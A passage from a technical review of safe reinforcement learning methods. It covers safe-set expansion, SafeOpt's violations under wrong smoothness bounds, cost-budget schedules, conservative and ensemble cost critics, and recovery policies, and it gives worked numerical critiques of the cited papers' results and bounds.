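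A designer who already knows which states are safe can skip expanding the safe set. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) collects all its data with a policy meant to stay inside a safe set fixed beforehand. According to the paper, keeping the policy strictly inside that set can be difficult in some environments, and in practice the method allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

### Violations when the smoothness assumption is wrong

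Safe-set expansion avoids violations only if the safety value is as smooth as the designer assumed. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when it is less smooth, using SafeOpt, the algorithm that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt tunes settings, such as those of a robot's controller, and can jump straight to any setting it has certified as safe. A violation here means trying a setting whose true value is below the threshold.

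The safety margin in SafeOpt depends on a bound on the function's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Some versions used a correct or incorrect bound on the norm, and another used a fixed margin of two standard deviations, a common shortcut.

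| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed margin | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO, Lipschitz constant only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

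With the bound of 2.5, the algorithm should have violated the constraint in at most 1% of runs, but on the worst function it did so in 13%. Choosing a very high bound to be safe often prevents the algorithm from exploring at all. Even with the correct bound, nearly a third of the runs never started exploring.

The correct bound on the norm is also very hard to find. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no way to derive it from what they typically know about a system, so an algorithm that depends on it can't guarantee safety in practice. Other assumptions can be wrong too. In an experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt violated its safety requirement because the model assumed the wrong distance over which values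 stay similar.

One response is to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and sets the bound based on their norms. This replaces the guess with another assumption, that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms.

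Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. An engineer can sometimes get such a constant from physics or from a good simulation. The experimenters calculated theirs from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO's zeros in the table don't show that the constant is easy to get in practice.

Murali and colleagues also rely on a known Lipschitz constant, which they suggest is more intuitive to estimate from data than the norm. Fiedler and colleagues object that where no violation is acceptable, the trials needed for such an estimate would also have to be safe. That objection seems right for an agent that starts with only its seed set, but it has less force if the data come from a simulator or a similar machine.

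### Pessimism in the cost budget

A designer can also leave the critic's estimates unchanged and start training with a stricter cost limit than the task requires. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) call this method Simmer in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. They had observed that agents with a lower limit, or safety budget, usually had smaller bursts of cost during training, so Simmer starts with a low budget and raises it step by step to the real one. It also adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can account for how much cost it may still incur in the episode.

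The schedule can be fixed in advance or adapt to the agent's behaviour. One adaptive version uses a controller like those in thermostats, and another uses a small, separate reinforcement learner. Both tend to raise the budget when the agent's costs are well below it and lower it when costs are well above it.

On six navigation tasks from Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25, adding 5 every 200 epochs, or about 10.6 million time steps. They compared Simmer with the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, on which this version of Simmer builds, using the cost rate, which is the average cost per time step over all of training. On PointGoal1, the cost rate was 0.0177 with Simmer and 0.0251 without it. Simmer reduced the cost rate by 22% to 30% across the six tasks, and the final policies had similar costs and mostly similar returns.

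The lower budget alone would explain most of this reduction. Four stages of equal length with budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 have an average budget of 17.5, which is 70% of 25, and the cost rate on PointGoal1 also fell to about 70%. Both agents seem to have incurred roughly as much cost as their budgets allowed. An agent with a constant budget of 17.5 would presumably have incurred about the same total cost, but its final policy would have had to meet a stricter limit than the task requires, whereas the schedule lets the agent use the full budget at the end.

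Sootla and colleagues also tested the adaptive versions on a simulated pendulum, where every episode had to stay within the budget. Both had fewer violating episodes than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. When the limit applied only to the average cost, adding the remaining budget to the state prevented almost all violations without the schedule.

Simmer requires a task that the agent can solve at every budget in the schedule. It also needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. It doesn't prevent an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues call inevitable for an approach like theirs that starts without a model of the environment. A lower starting budget makes the burst smaller, but the agent still has to incur some cost before it can learn which actions incur cost.

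## Training the cost critic to overestimate risk

High initial risk estimates fade because ordinary training does nothing to keep them high. A conservative critic's training loss includes an extra term that pushes its estimates above the true risk at every update, especially for actions absent from the data. The main example is the Conservative Safety Critics algorithm of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, which needs only a binary failure signal.

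### The conservative loss

The algorithm adapts conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from stored data that deliberately underestimates the reward of actions the data don't cover. For costs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign. Their critic minimizes

½ E[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ] + α ( E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_policy[Q(s,a)] )

The first part is the usual squared difference between the estimate and its bootstrapped target. In the second part, both averages run over states in the replay buffer, but E_data uses the action the agent took there, while E_policy uses an action drawn from the current policy. Minimizing the loss therefore lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for the actions the policy would choose now. The weight α controls the strength of both effects.

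For a table with one entry per state and action, the minimum has a simple form. Let π be the probability that the policy chooses an action in some state, and β that action's share of the records for the state. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = target + α (π/β − 1)

Suppose the running robot's policy chooses a leap 30% of the time in a certain stance and a hop 70% of the time, while the records for that stance are 20% leaps and 80% hops. With α = 0.5, the loss adds 0.25 to the leap's estimate and subtracts about 0.06 from the hop's. Weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, the average overestimate is about 0.03. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average, but it can slightly underestimate the risk of actions that the policy now takes less often than before.

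This loss counteracts the fading of high initial cost estimates. If the filter blocks leaps but the policy keeps proposing them, leaps appear less often in the data than in the policy's proposals, and the loss keeps raising their estimated cost. But the loss doesn't depend on how dangerous an action is, so it raises the estimate for a harmless new action as much as for a fatal one.

It also adds little at the start of training. The buffer then holds only data from the initial policy, so π and β are nearly equal for every action and the two averages almost cancel. π and β differ only because of the filter's choices, which depend on a critic that has barely been trained.

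### A threshold close to zero

The filter, which draws up to 100 candidate actions, has a risk threshold ε that changes during training. The algorithm recomputes it from the failure rate in the previous epoch, a batch of episodes:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − previous failure rate)

Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the values in the main experiments, the threshold ε is 0.0003 if no episode in the previous epoch failed. It is 0.0001 after a failure rate of 2%, 0 after 3% and −0.0002 after 5%. The algorithm sets the previous failure rate to χ before the first epoch, so the first threshold is 0.

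A predicted probability can't be negative, so whenever the recent failure rate exceeds χ, no action passes the safety check and the agent takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. This will usually happen early in training. In an epoch of 33 episodes or fewer, a single failure is enough to cause it.

The filter then reduces to picking the minimum of an inaccurate critic. This still helps if the critic ranks the candidates correctly, even if all its estimates are too high or too low. But the bias towards underestimated actions grows with the number of candidates. If every candidate has a true risk of 0.2 and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.07 on average. (A neural network's errors for similar actions are correlated, so the real effect is probably smaller.)

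Even the highest threshold is very strict. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 3% chance of a fall has a value below 0.0003 only if the fall is at least about 460 steps away, and an episode in these experiments lasts 500 steps. The filter would therefore reject most actions of a policy that exactly met the limit. The threshold is this strict because the proof behind the formula requires a limit on an action's advantage, which is how much riskier the action is than the policy's average action in the same state, but the filter applies that limit to the action's total risk.

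Bharadhwaj and colleagues also say the practical version chooses the lowest-risk candidate among those that pass. If the agent always draws all 100 candidates, it picks the same action whatever the threshold is.

### The limited policy update and Theorem 1

The policy update penalizes the overestimated risk, and the algorithm keeps each update small by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies to at most δ. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. If a proposed step is too large, the algorithm shrinks it repeatedly, up to 20 times, and keeps the old policy if no step qualifies. The steps have to be small because a failure rate measured with one policy poorly predicts the failure rate of another policy that visits different states.

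Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − ω, the new policy's probability of failing in an episode, V_new, satisfies

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the error in the measured failure rate, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage, so a more conservative critic lowers the bound. The last term allows for the change in policy. It contains ε_C, which is found by taking the absolute value of the average advantage of the new policy's actions in each state and choosing the largest. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that nobody can calculate ε_C before the update and that the best available bound on it is 2.

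Their appendix gives δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With ε_C = 2, the slack term is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 2 / 0.01² ≈ 2,800

The theorem thus guarantees only that a probability is less than about 2,800, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Δ would have to be about 28 to cancel the slack, and the proof's condition on Δ gives the same figure. But the algorithm caps the critic's estimates at 1. If the estimates also stay above 0, the true and estimated advantages both lie between −1 and 1, so Δ can't exceed 2 and can remove at most 200 of the 2,800.

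Even with a less pessimistic ε_C, the slack stays above 1 unless ε_C is below about 0.0007. Smaller policy updates would also reduce the slack, but with ε_C = 2, reducing it to 0.01 requires a δ of about 10⁻¹³, so small that the policy would hardly change.

The theorem also presupposes that every action the agent executes has passed the filter, which is false whenever the agent falls back on the lowest-risk candidate. None of this means the algorithm is unsafe, but the evidence for its safety has to come from experiments. (Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use Theorem 1 to derive a bound on the total number of failures.)

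### Fewer failures, but not from the start

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds for each. In two tasks, an agent crosses a maze with traps, as a point in one and as a car in the other. In another two, a robot arm must push a block without toppling it in one task and without moving it out of a marked area in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot must walk without falling. A violation is a catastrophic failure that ends the episode. In the mazes, this happens only after the agent has spent 25 steps inside traps, and the agent gets no cost signal until then. For the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

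The algorithm had a failure rate up to 50% lower than earlier methods during training, with comparable or better rewards. The comparison included Constrained Policy Optimization, an unconstrained algorithm with and without a fixed penalty for failures, and a method that uses 20 cost critics. Constrained Policy Optimization and the 20-critic method also eventually reached failure rates near zero, but the algorithm with the conservative critic did so much earlier in training, when most violations happen.

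Overestimating risk still didn't prevent the first failures. Even with χ = 0 there were quite a few, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's large errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 time steps. An average failure rate above 3% over that period would mean more than 15 failures.

In an appendix, they acknowledge that the safety guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is incorrect and the agent gives up looking for a permitted action after 100 draws, but say that it holds for the majority of training. Because the slack term is large, the useful result is that the observed failure rate stayed within the limit, though this was not guaranteed.

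It is hard to tell from the experiments which part of the algorithm prevents the failures. With χ = 0, the threshold is never above zero, so the filter does little except pick the lowest-risk candidate. Yet failures became rarer as χ decreased, which suggests that this fallback rule and the stricter policy update prevent many of them.

Setting α to 0.05, 0.5 or 5 gave nearly the same performance, although with a tabular critic the overestimate is proportional to α and would grow a hundredfold across that range. The cap at 1 may limit the difference, or the conservative term may matter less than the filter and the small policy updates. Testing α = 0 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test. It reports that adding 1,000 labelled samples to the buffer beforehand reduced failures further.

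### Ensembles of critics

Designers can also make the risk estimate too high without a special loss by training several critics from different random starting points and combining their outputs so that the estimate rises when they differ. The outputs should be similar where there is plenty of data, so the overestimate is small there.

Wu and colleagues take the mean of the critics' estimates and add k times their standard deviation. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four estimates, so one low estimate can't make an action count as safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the critics predict whether the agent will remain safe over a fixed number of steps. The method combines their predictions using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the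 worst part of a distribution.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents a related algorithm, COX-Q, whose cost critics each predict a range of possible costs instead of one average. COX-Q pools these predictions and discards the lowest values before averaging the rest.

Suppose five critics estimate the risk of a leap at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, and the risk threshold is 0.3. Whether the leap passes depends on the rule:

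| Rule | Combined estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | passes |
| Mean without the lowest estimate | 0.24 | passes |
| Mean plus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.27 | passes |
| Mean of the two highest | 0.35 | blocked |
| Highest | 0.40 | blocked |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 0.46 | blocked |

Wu and colleagues tested their rule on the Lagrangian algorithm whose critic had severely underestimated costs. With k = 2, the critic's estimates exceeded the measured costs on both example tasks, and the policy satisfied the constraint better.

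When failures are rare, all the critics in an ensemble can still estimate a risk near zero. Their estimates differ only if something in their training differs. Wu and colleagues train all their critics on the same data and vary only the initial weights. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, also vary the data by leaving out a random fifth of each batch for each of their five critics. They warn that neither agreement nor disagreement among the critics proves whether an action is safe.

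Hou and colleagues leave the cost estimates unchanged and add the critics' disagreement to the policy update as a penalty. The Lagrange multiplier scales both this penalty and the predicted cost, so the penalty has no effect while the multiplier is zero, which may be the case until the agent exceeds its cost limit. The penalty is also small. With the paper's default settings, it is about 0.2% of the critics' standard deviation, whereas Wu and colleagues' final algorithm adds 50%.

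Over 175 runs on five tasks, no competing method had both a higher return than BCPPO and a lower average cost in its rare, highest-cost episodes. Hou and colleagues state that the penalty does not guarantee safety.

Using just two critics and taking the higher estimate takes less compute. When Gao and colleagues tried this with a Lagrangian method on two navigation tasks, it reduced but didn't eliminate the underestimation. They suggest that the two networks' errors remain correlated because neural networks adapt slowly.

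Large ensembles take more computation, which matters if a robot has to check every action before moving. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, replaces the ensemble with one network that outputs both a risk and an uncertainty in a single pass. Its filter uses both, so it can reject an action with a low predicted risk if the critic is too uncertain.

### A memory of dangerous states

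The algorithm of Gao and colleagues, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), puts its extra cost for resembling past unsafe states into the critic's target, which becomes

c + βc′ + γ Q(s′,a′)

where c is the real cost, c′ the extra cost and β its weight. Through bootstrapping, the extra cost also raises the estimates for actions that lead towards the stored states.

To calculate c′, the algorithm compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers and finds the ten nearest states in memory. The similarity to each is

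0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

and c′ is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities, which the algorithm then rescales. An exact match has a similarity of 1. At a distance of 0.03 the similarity is about 0.5, and at 0.1 it is about 0.09. The memory thus reacts mostly to close matches. This makes it less likely to discourage harmless behaviour that only vaguely resembles an accident, but it gives little protection against a new kind of hazard.

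A permanent extra cost would keep the critic's estimates wrong, so MICE adjusts the extra cost's weight, β. It compares the critic's estimate with the costs the agent incurred along recent trajectories, then raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers it if it was too high. It also multiplies the new β by γⁿ at the nth update, which ensures that the estimates eventually converge to the correct values. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.007 by the 500th update, so the extra cost has nearly vanished by then even if the critic still underestimates costs.

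Gao and colleagues combined MICE with Constrained Policy Optimization and with the PID Lagrangian method. They tested it on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using six seeds and 10 million steps per run. A violation here is an average cost per episode above 25. On the running tasks, MICE kept the average cost below 25 throughout training, though a robot could still break the speed limit in some steps. Across the eight tasks, MICE had fewer violations than the methods they compared it with and similar or better returns, but the paper shows this only in learning curves and gives no counts.

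In one of their experiments, raising the cost estimate further didn't always make the agent safer. They replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and the agent violated the constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. A likely reason is that a constant raises the estimates for all actions equally, so it gives the policy no information about which to avoid.

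The paper also proves an upper bound on the cost after each update, with the same slack term as in Theorem 1. With the paper's trust region of 0.01 and discount factor of 0.99, the slack is about 1,400 times the largest average cost advantage, so the bound is far above the cost limit of 25 unless that advantage is tiny.

### Conservatism where the critic is uncertain

MICE concentrates the overestimate near known dangers, while the Uncertain Safety Critic, from *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), concentrates it where the critic lacks data and predicts a high cost. Bethell and colleagues object that a uniformly conservative critic can flatten the cost estimates. A policy learns from the slope of these estimates, meaning how the predicted cost changes when an action changes slightly. If the critic rates every action near a hazard at almost 1, the slope is close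 to zero and the policy can't learn from it which actions are safer.

For each record in a batch, the algorithm calculates u, a measure of how strongly the critic's parameters would respond to a small change in that record. A high u means that the critic has seen little similar data. The weight of the conservative term is then log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. (The formula for the conservative term, as printed, would raise the estimates for recorded actions and lower them for random ones. That is the opposite of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss and doesn't fit the paper's description of the method.)

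After each update, a refinement step picks the records the critic is least certain about and gives each an artificial cost target, interpolated from similar records about which the critic is confident. The algorithm moves the critic's estimates towards these targets but limits how far they can change. Interpolation assumes that risk varies smoothly between neighbouring records, which may be wrong near a cliff.

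Bethell and colleagues tested their critic on six simulated tasks. The first number in each cell is the average cost per episode and the second is the average reward:

| Task (cost limit) | No constraint | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 1.05 / 6.57 | 1.02 / 6.60 | 1.03 / 6.56 | 0.96 / 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 5.36 / 8.74 | 5.65 / 7.54 | 5.28 / 8.65 | 5.05 / 8.84 |
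| CarButton1 (5.0) | 9.50 / 6.20 | 5.96 / 5.12 | 5.57 / 5.48 | 6.01 / 6.38 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 10.30 / 7.51 | 4.04 / 2.48 | 6.49 / 6.45 | 6.32 / 7.69 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 8.19 / −4.36 | 3.18 / 1.98 | 3.91 / −1.53 | 3.20 / 3.92 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 / 5.71 | 0.32 / 3.19 | 2.71 / 4.13 | 0.20 / 3.76 |

The paper's summary reports about 40% fewer safety violations. The nearest match in its results is CarButton1, where the Uncertain Safety Critic had a cost of 6.01, 37% lower than the 9.50 of an agent with no constraint. The ordinary and conservative critics both had lower costs than the Uncertain Safety Critic on that task, and all three exceeded the limit of 5.

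The Uncertain Safety Critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four. Most of the differences in cost are small compared with the variation the paper reports, and the average cost was within the limit on only two tasks. These costs are averages, so they don't show how many violations occurred.

The table compares an ordinary critic with a conservative one, a comparison missing from Bharadhwaj and colleagues' paper. The conservative critic led to a lower cost on only two of the six tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, the cost was more than eight times as high as with the ordinary critic. These results show that adding a conservative term won't reliably reduce violations. They don't refute the earlier result, because they vary widely and the algorithms differ from those in the original paper.

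The evidence on flattened slopes is clearer. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared three critics' predicted cost maps with the true hazards. The error in the slopes was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic. The conservative critic was the most accurate on the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04. It apparently marked the right areas as dangerous, but its slopes were a poor guide for the policy to leave them.

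### Blocked exploration

An agent with a conservative critic also gives up some reward. If the cost limit is 25 and the critic overestimates by 10, the agent has to keep its true cost below 15, which leaves 40% of its budget unused. Wu and colleagues point out that the policies whose overestimated costs meet the limit are a subset of those whose true costs do, and the best policy may lie outside that subset.

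Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if α is too large, no action may ever pass the filter, and an agent that waits for one would never act. Their fallback rule prevents this. They also found that the agent learned its task more slowly with a stricter χ. For tasks that are hard to solve at all, such as those where the robot is unstable, they expect the method to fail without further assumptions and suggest starting with easier versions.

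An ensemble avoids some of this if its critics come to agree. Wu and colleagues encourage agreement by stabilizing the policy. They replace the Lagrange multiplier λ in the policy update with

max( 0, λ − b(d − estimated cost) )

where d is the cost limit and b a positive constant. With λ = 2, b = 0.1 and d = 25, the penalty per unit of cost rises to 3 if the estimated cost is 35 and drops to 0.5 if it is 10. The policy returns quickly when it crosses the limit but isn't pushed further away once it is well below it.

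As the policy settles, it collects more data about the same region, and the critics' estimates there differ less. The safety margin shrinks as a result, so the agent can use more of its cost budget. On two example tasks, the cost of training episodes became steadier and moved closer to the limit. But the margin shrinks only in the region the policy already visits, so it may still block a better policy elsewhere.

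COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, explores more deliberately. It learns cautious cost estimates but collects data with a separate exploration policy, which shifts each action. If the predicted cost is within the limit, the algorithm shifts the action in the direction with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. If the predicted cost is too high, it chooses a direction that should increase reward without increasing cost. It then shortens the shift if the full length would take the predicted cost over the limit, and it reduces the maximum length when costs in recent data have been too high.

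This lets the agent learn about actions that a cautious policy would avoid, while limiting the cost incurred during exploration. But the limit depends on the same critics. Li and colleagues state that the method does not effectively control the cost of collecting data when the critics lack data and are unreliable, especially early in training. They suggest adding a model of the environment or reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which an agent can still avoid failure.

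## Recovery policies that take over when predicted risk is high

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' fallback rule picks the least risky candidate action, but all the candidates come from a policy that has learned to earn reward. A robot that is tipping over may need a movement this policy would almost never propose. A recovery policy learns only to reduce risk, and it takes over when the predicted risk is too high.

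*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version, meant to let robots practise without a person resetting the scene after every attempt. The agent learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which returns the robot to its starting position. It also learns a value function that predicts how well a reset would go. When the predicted value is low, the robot is probably about to enter a state it can't return from, so the agent aborts the attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. In their algorithm, Recovery RL, the recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state.

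### Two policies and a switching rule

Recovery RL trains a task policy, which maximizes reward and ignores safety, together with a recovery policy and a cost critic. It pretrains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the agent starts its task. During the task, the critic estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate is above the threshold ε, the agent executes an action from the recovery policy instead. After each step, the algorithm updates both policies and the critic.

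The threshold divides all pairs of state and action into a safe set,

{ (s,a) : Q(s,a) ≤ ε }

and a recovery set, which contains every other pair. The same stance can be in the safe set when the robot proposes a hop and in the recovery set when it proposes a leap. A critic that rated only states would be simpler, but the agent would then have to reach an unsafe state before recovery began.

The task policy proposes a new action at every step, so it regains control as soon as one of its actions passes the risk check. The agent doesn't check the recovery action against the threshold because it has no other fallback.

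Thananjeyan and colleagues separate the task policy from the recovery policy because reward and safety often conflict, and a single policy that optimizes both may do poorly at each. Recovery still depends on the critic, because the recovery policy learns by minimizing the critic's risk estimate. An error in the critic can therefore affect both when recovery starts and what the robot does next.

### Recording the proposed action

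Suppose the running robot reaches a gap. Its reward critic assigns a value of 10 to leaping and 6 to walking around it. The task policy selects the leap, but the cost critic's predicted risk is too high, so the recovery policy takes over and makes the robot step back, which leads to a total reward of 2.

If the algorithm records the step back as the action, the value of stepping back moves towards 2. The value of the leap stays at 10, because the robot never leaps. The task policy therefore proposes the leap again, and the robot can spend the rest of training stepping back from the gap.

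Recovery RL instead relabels the task policy's record as if the leap had led to the step back and its reward. The value of the leap then falls towards 2, and the task policy learns to walk around. In a simulated block-lifting task, the agent rarely succeeded without relabelling. The cost critic and the recovery policy still learn from the action the robot really took, because they would learn from a relabelled record that leaping is safe.

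To the task policy, the recovery policy is part of the environment: when it proposes a leap, the robot steps back. The task policy therefore learns that leaps bring little reward, but not that they are dangerous, which is a problem if somebody later removes the recovery policy. If stepping back happened to help with the task, the task policy could even learn to propose leaps to trigger it.

Relabelling also depends on the learning algorithm. Recovery RL trains its task policy with SAC, which can learn from stored actions that another policy chose. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, point out that the same approach biases PPO, a popular algorithm that assumes the current policy chose every action in its data. Their method omits the recovery steps when it adjusts the policy's action probabilities. The gradient is

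E[ ( Σ ∇ log π(a|s) ) × total reward ]

where the sum covers only the steps on which the main policy had control. The total reward still includes the recovery steps, so the policy learns when an intervention was costly. The estimate is unbiased because the recovery policy stays fixed, and its action probabilities therefore don't change when the main policy's parameters do.

On three simulated running and walking robots, with ten seeds each, SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than ordinary PPO, with similar or higher final reward. SafeExplorer doesn't use a learned cost critic to trigger recovery, so these results don't show what one can achieve. Instead, the designer specifies how far the robot may stray from an upright pose, and the algorithm widens this region during training. The robot also starts training with a working recovery controller. Even so, 8.7% of the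 interventions on Ant, a four-legged robot, ended in a fall.

### Learned reactions and planned recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs an action directly. The algorithm adjusts the network to lower the critic's estimate for its actions.

The model-based version learns to predict the next state and uses those predictions to plan. It looks for a sequence of actions that minimizes

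Q(s₀,a₀) + Q(s₁,a₁) + … + Q(s_H,a_H)

where s₀ is the current state, the later states are predictions, and H is between 5 and 15 steps, depending on the task. On tasks without images, the planner draws 400 sequences, keeps the best 40 and searches near them, for five rounds in total. It makes a new plan at each step, so later observations can correct a bad prediction.

Both versions did well on the navigation tasks, but planning worked much better on the two tasks where a robot had to lift a block out of a group. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for the critic's errors. This is plausible, because a network that minimizes a single estimate can settle on an action whose risk the critic underestimates, whereas a plan has to look safe for several steps in a row.

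Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, found the reverse on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes or kicks objects. During a million training steps per task, planning led to 11% to 130% more failed episodes than a learned recovery policy. But their recovery policy had learned from 120 examples of successful recoveries, and their planner chose the most rewarding plan that met the safety threshold instead of the safest one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about the value of good examples than about planning in general.

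### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten seeds each. A constraint violation ends the episode. In four tasks, an agent crosses a space without hitting obstacles or walls, and in one of these it receives only images. The other two are Object Extraction, in which a robot lifts a red block without tipping any block by 15 degrees or more, and a harder version with a second arm that moves back and forth.

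They compared it with five earlier safety methods and an unconstrained agent. All the methods that used a cost critic had the same pretrained one, so the comparison mainly measures what each does with the critic. The researchers tuned every method for the highest value of

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

with both counts running from the start of training. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method on each task.

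Recovery RL also controlled a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, using an overhead camera as a guide. The ratio for Recovery RL was about three times that of the next best method. This test included only three runs per method and two baselines, a Lagrangian method and an unconstrained agent.

The ratio makes it hard to tell how many violations Recovery RL prevented. If two agents succeed equally often, a ratio 20 times higher could mean 0 violations instead of 19, or 100 instead of 2,019. An agent can also improve its ratio by succeeding more often while violating the constraint just as often.

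The supplement shows violations only as curves. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every simulated task. On the tasks where another method had fewer violations, Recovery RL succeeded more often. On Object Extraction, the version that plans its recoveries had the most successes and the fewest violations.

### Dangers detected too late and dangers missed

When a violation occurs under Recovery RL, either the critic detected the danger and started recovery but the robot failed anyway, or the critic rated the action that caused the violation as safe and recovery never started. Thananjeyan and colleagues report how often recovery was already active when a violation occurred.

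The table below lists these shares with a rough measure of how early recovery can start. If a collision is certain in k steps, a perfect critic outputs γᵏ, so the discount factor and the threshold determine the largest k that triggers recovery.

| Task | Model-free: earliest start / recovery active | Model-based: earliest start / recovery active |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 2 | 3 steps / no figure | 3 steps / 100% |
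| Maze | 2 steps / 83% | 2 steps / 86% |
| Object Extraction | 4 steps / 95% | 6 steps / 98% |
| Object Extraction, moving arm | 6 steps / 55% | 8 steps / 27% |
| Image Maze | 5 steps / 72% | 5 steps / 58% |
| Surgical robot | 5 steps / 0% | not tested |

(The paper contradicts itself on Navigation 2. Its caption states that Recovery RL never violates constraints there, but a share of 100% requires at least one violation.)

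In Object Extraction, nearly all violations happened after recovery had begun. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that these include cases where the critic detected the danger too late for any action to help, so they don't necessarily mean the recovery policy chose badly. Their settings make late detection likely. When a collision was certain in the Maze, even a perfect critic wouldn't start recovery until it was two steps away.

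A lower threshold or a higher discount factor would start recovery earlier. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount factor too far, high risk estimates spread over so many states that it became hard to tell safe ones from unsafe ones. They suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic's risk estimates could be used to trigger a request for human help instead.

Recovery was not active at any of the surgical robot's violations because the critic had missed the danger every time, so neither a better recovery policy nor calling a person would have helped. With the moving arm, the critic often missed the danger, and recovery also often failed after it took over. The planning version missed the danger in nearly three quarters of its violations, although its settings allowed it to react earliest.

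These are shares of the violations that still occurred, so they don't measure how often recovery succeeded. A recovery policy could prevent 990 falls out of 1,000 and still be active during all of the other 10.

### Whose risk the critic should predict

The critic's risk estimate for an action depends on which policy controls the robot afterward. Suppose a leap leaves the robot in an awkward stance, from which it falls 40% of the time under its task policy but only 5% of the time under its recovery policy. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks the leap if the critic estimates risk under the task policy, but allows it if the critic estimates risk under the recovery policy.

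Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue for the second kind of critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*. They compare the agent to a beginner who has driven off several narrow roads and now avoids all of them, but who could practise on them safely with an expert ready to take over. They think Recovery RL blocks too much exploration because it judges states by the agent's own skill.

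Thananjeyan and colleagues define their critic as predicting the combined risk of the task policy and the recovery policy, including any later switch to recovery. The task policy's mistakes still raise that risk, because it keeps control until the estimate crosses the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues want to block only actions that lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent will fail whatever it does. Their method, DEA-RRL, trains the critic on the recovery policy's risk. In the ideal case, the critic satisfies

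Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ min Q(s′,a′) ]

where the minimum is over all actions a′ in the next state. This replaces the action the agent would normally take with the safest one available.

If the environment is deterministic and every dead end leads to failure within H steps, the ideal risk is 0 in every safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in every dead end. With γ = 0.95 and H = 10, the risk in a dead end is at least 0.63, so a threshold between 0 and 0.63 separates safe states from dead ends exactly. This assumes a perfect critic and an ideal recovery policy, and an agent has neither early in training.

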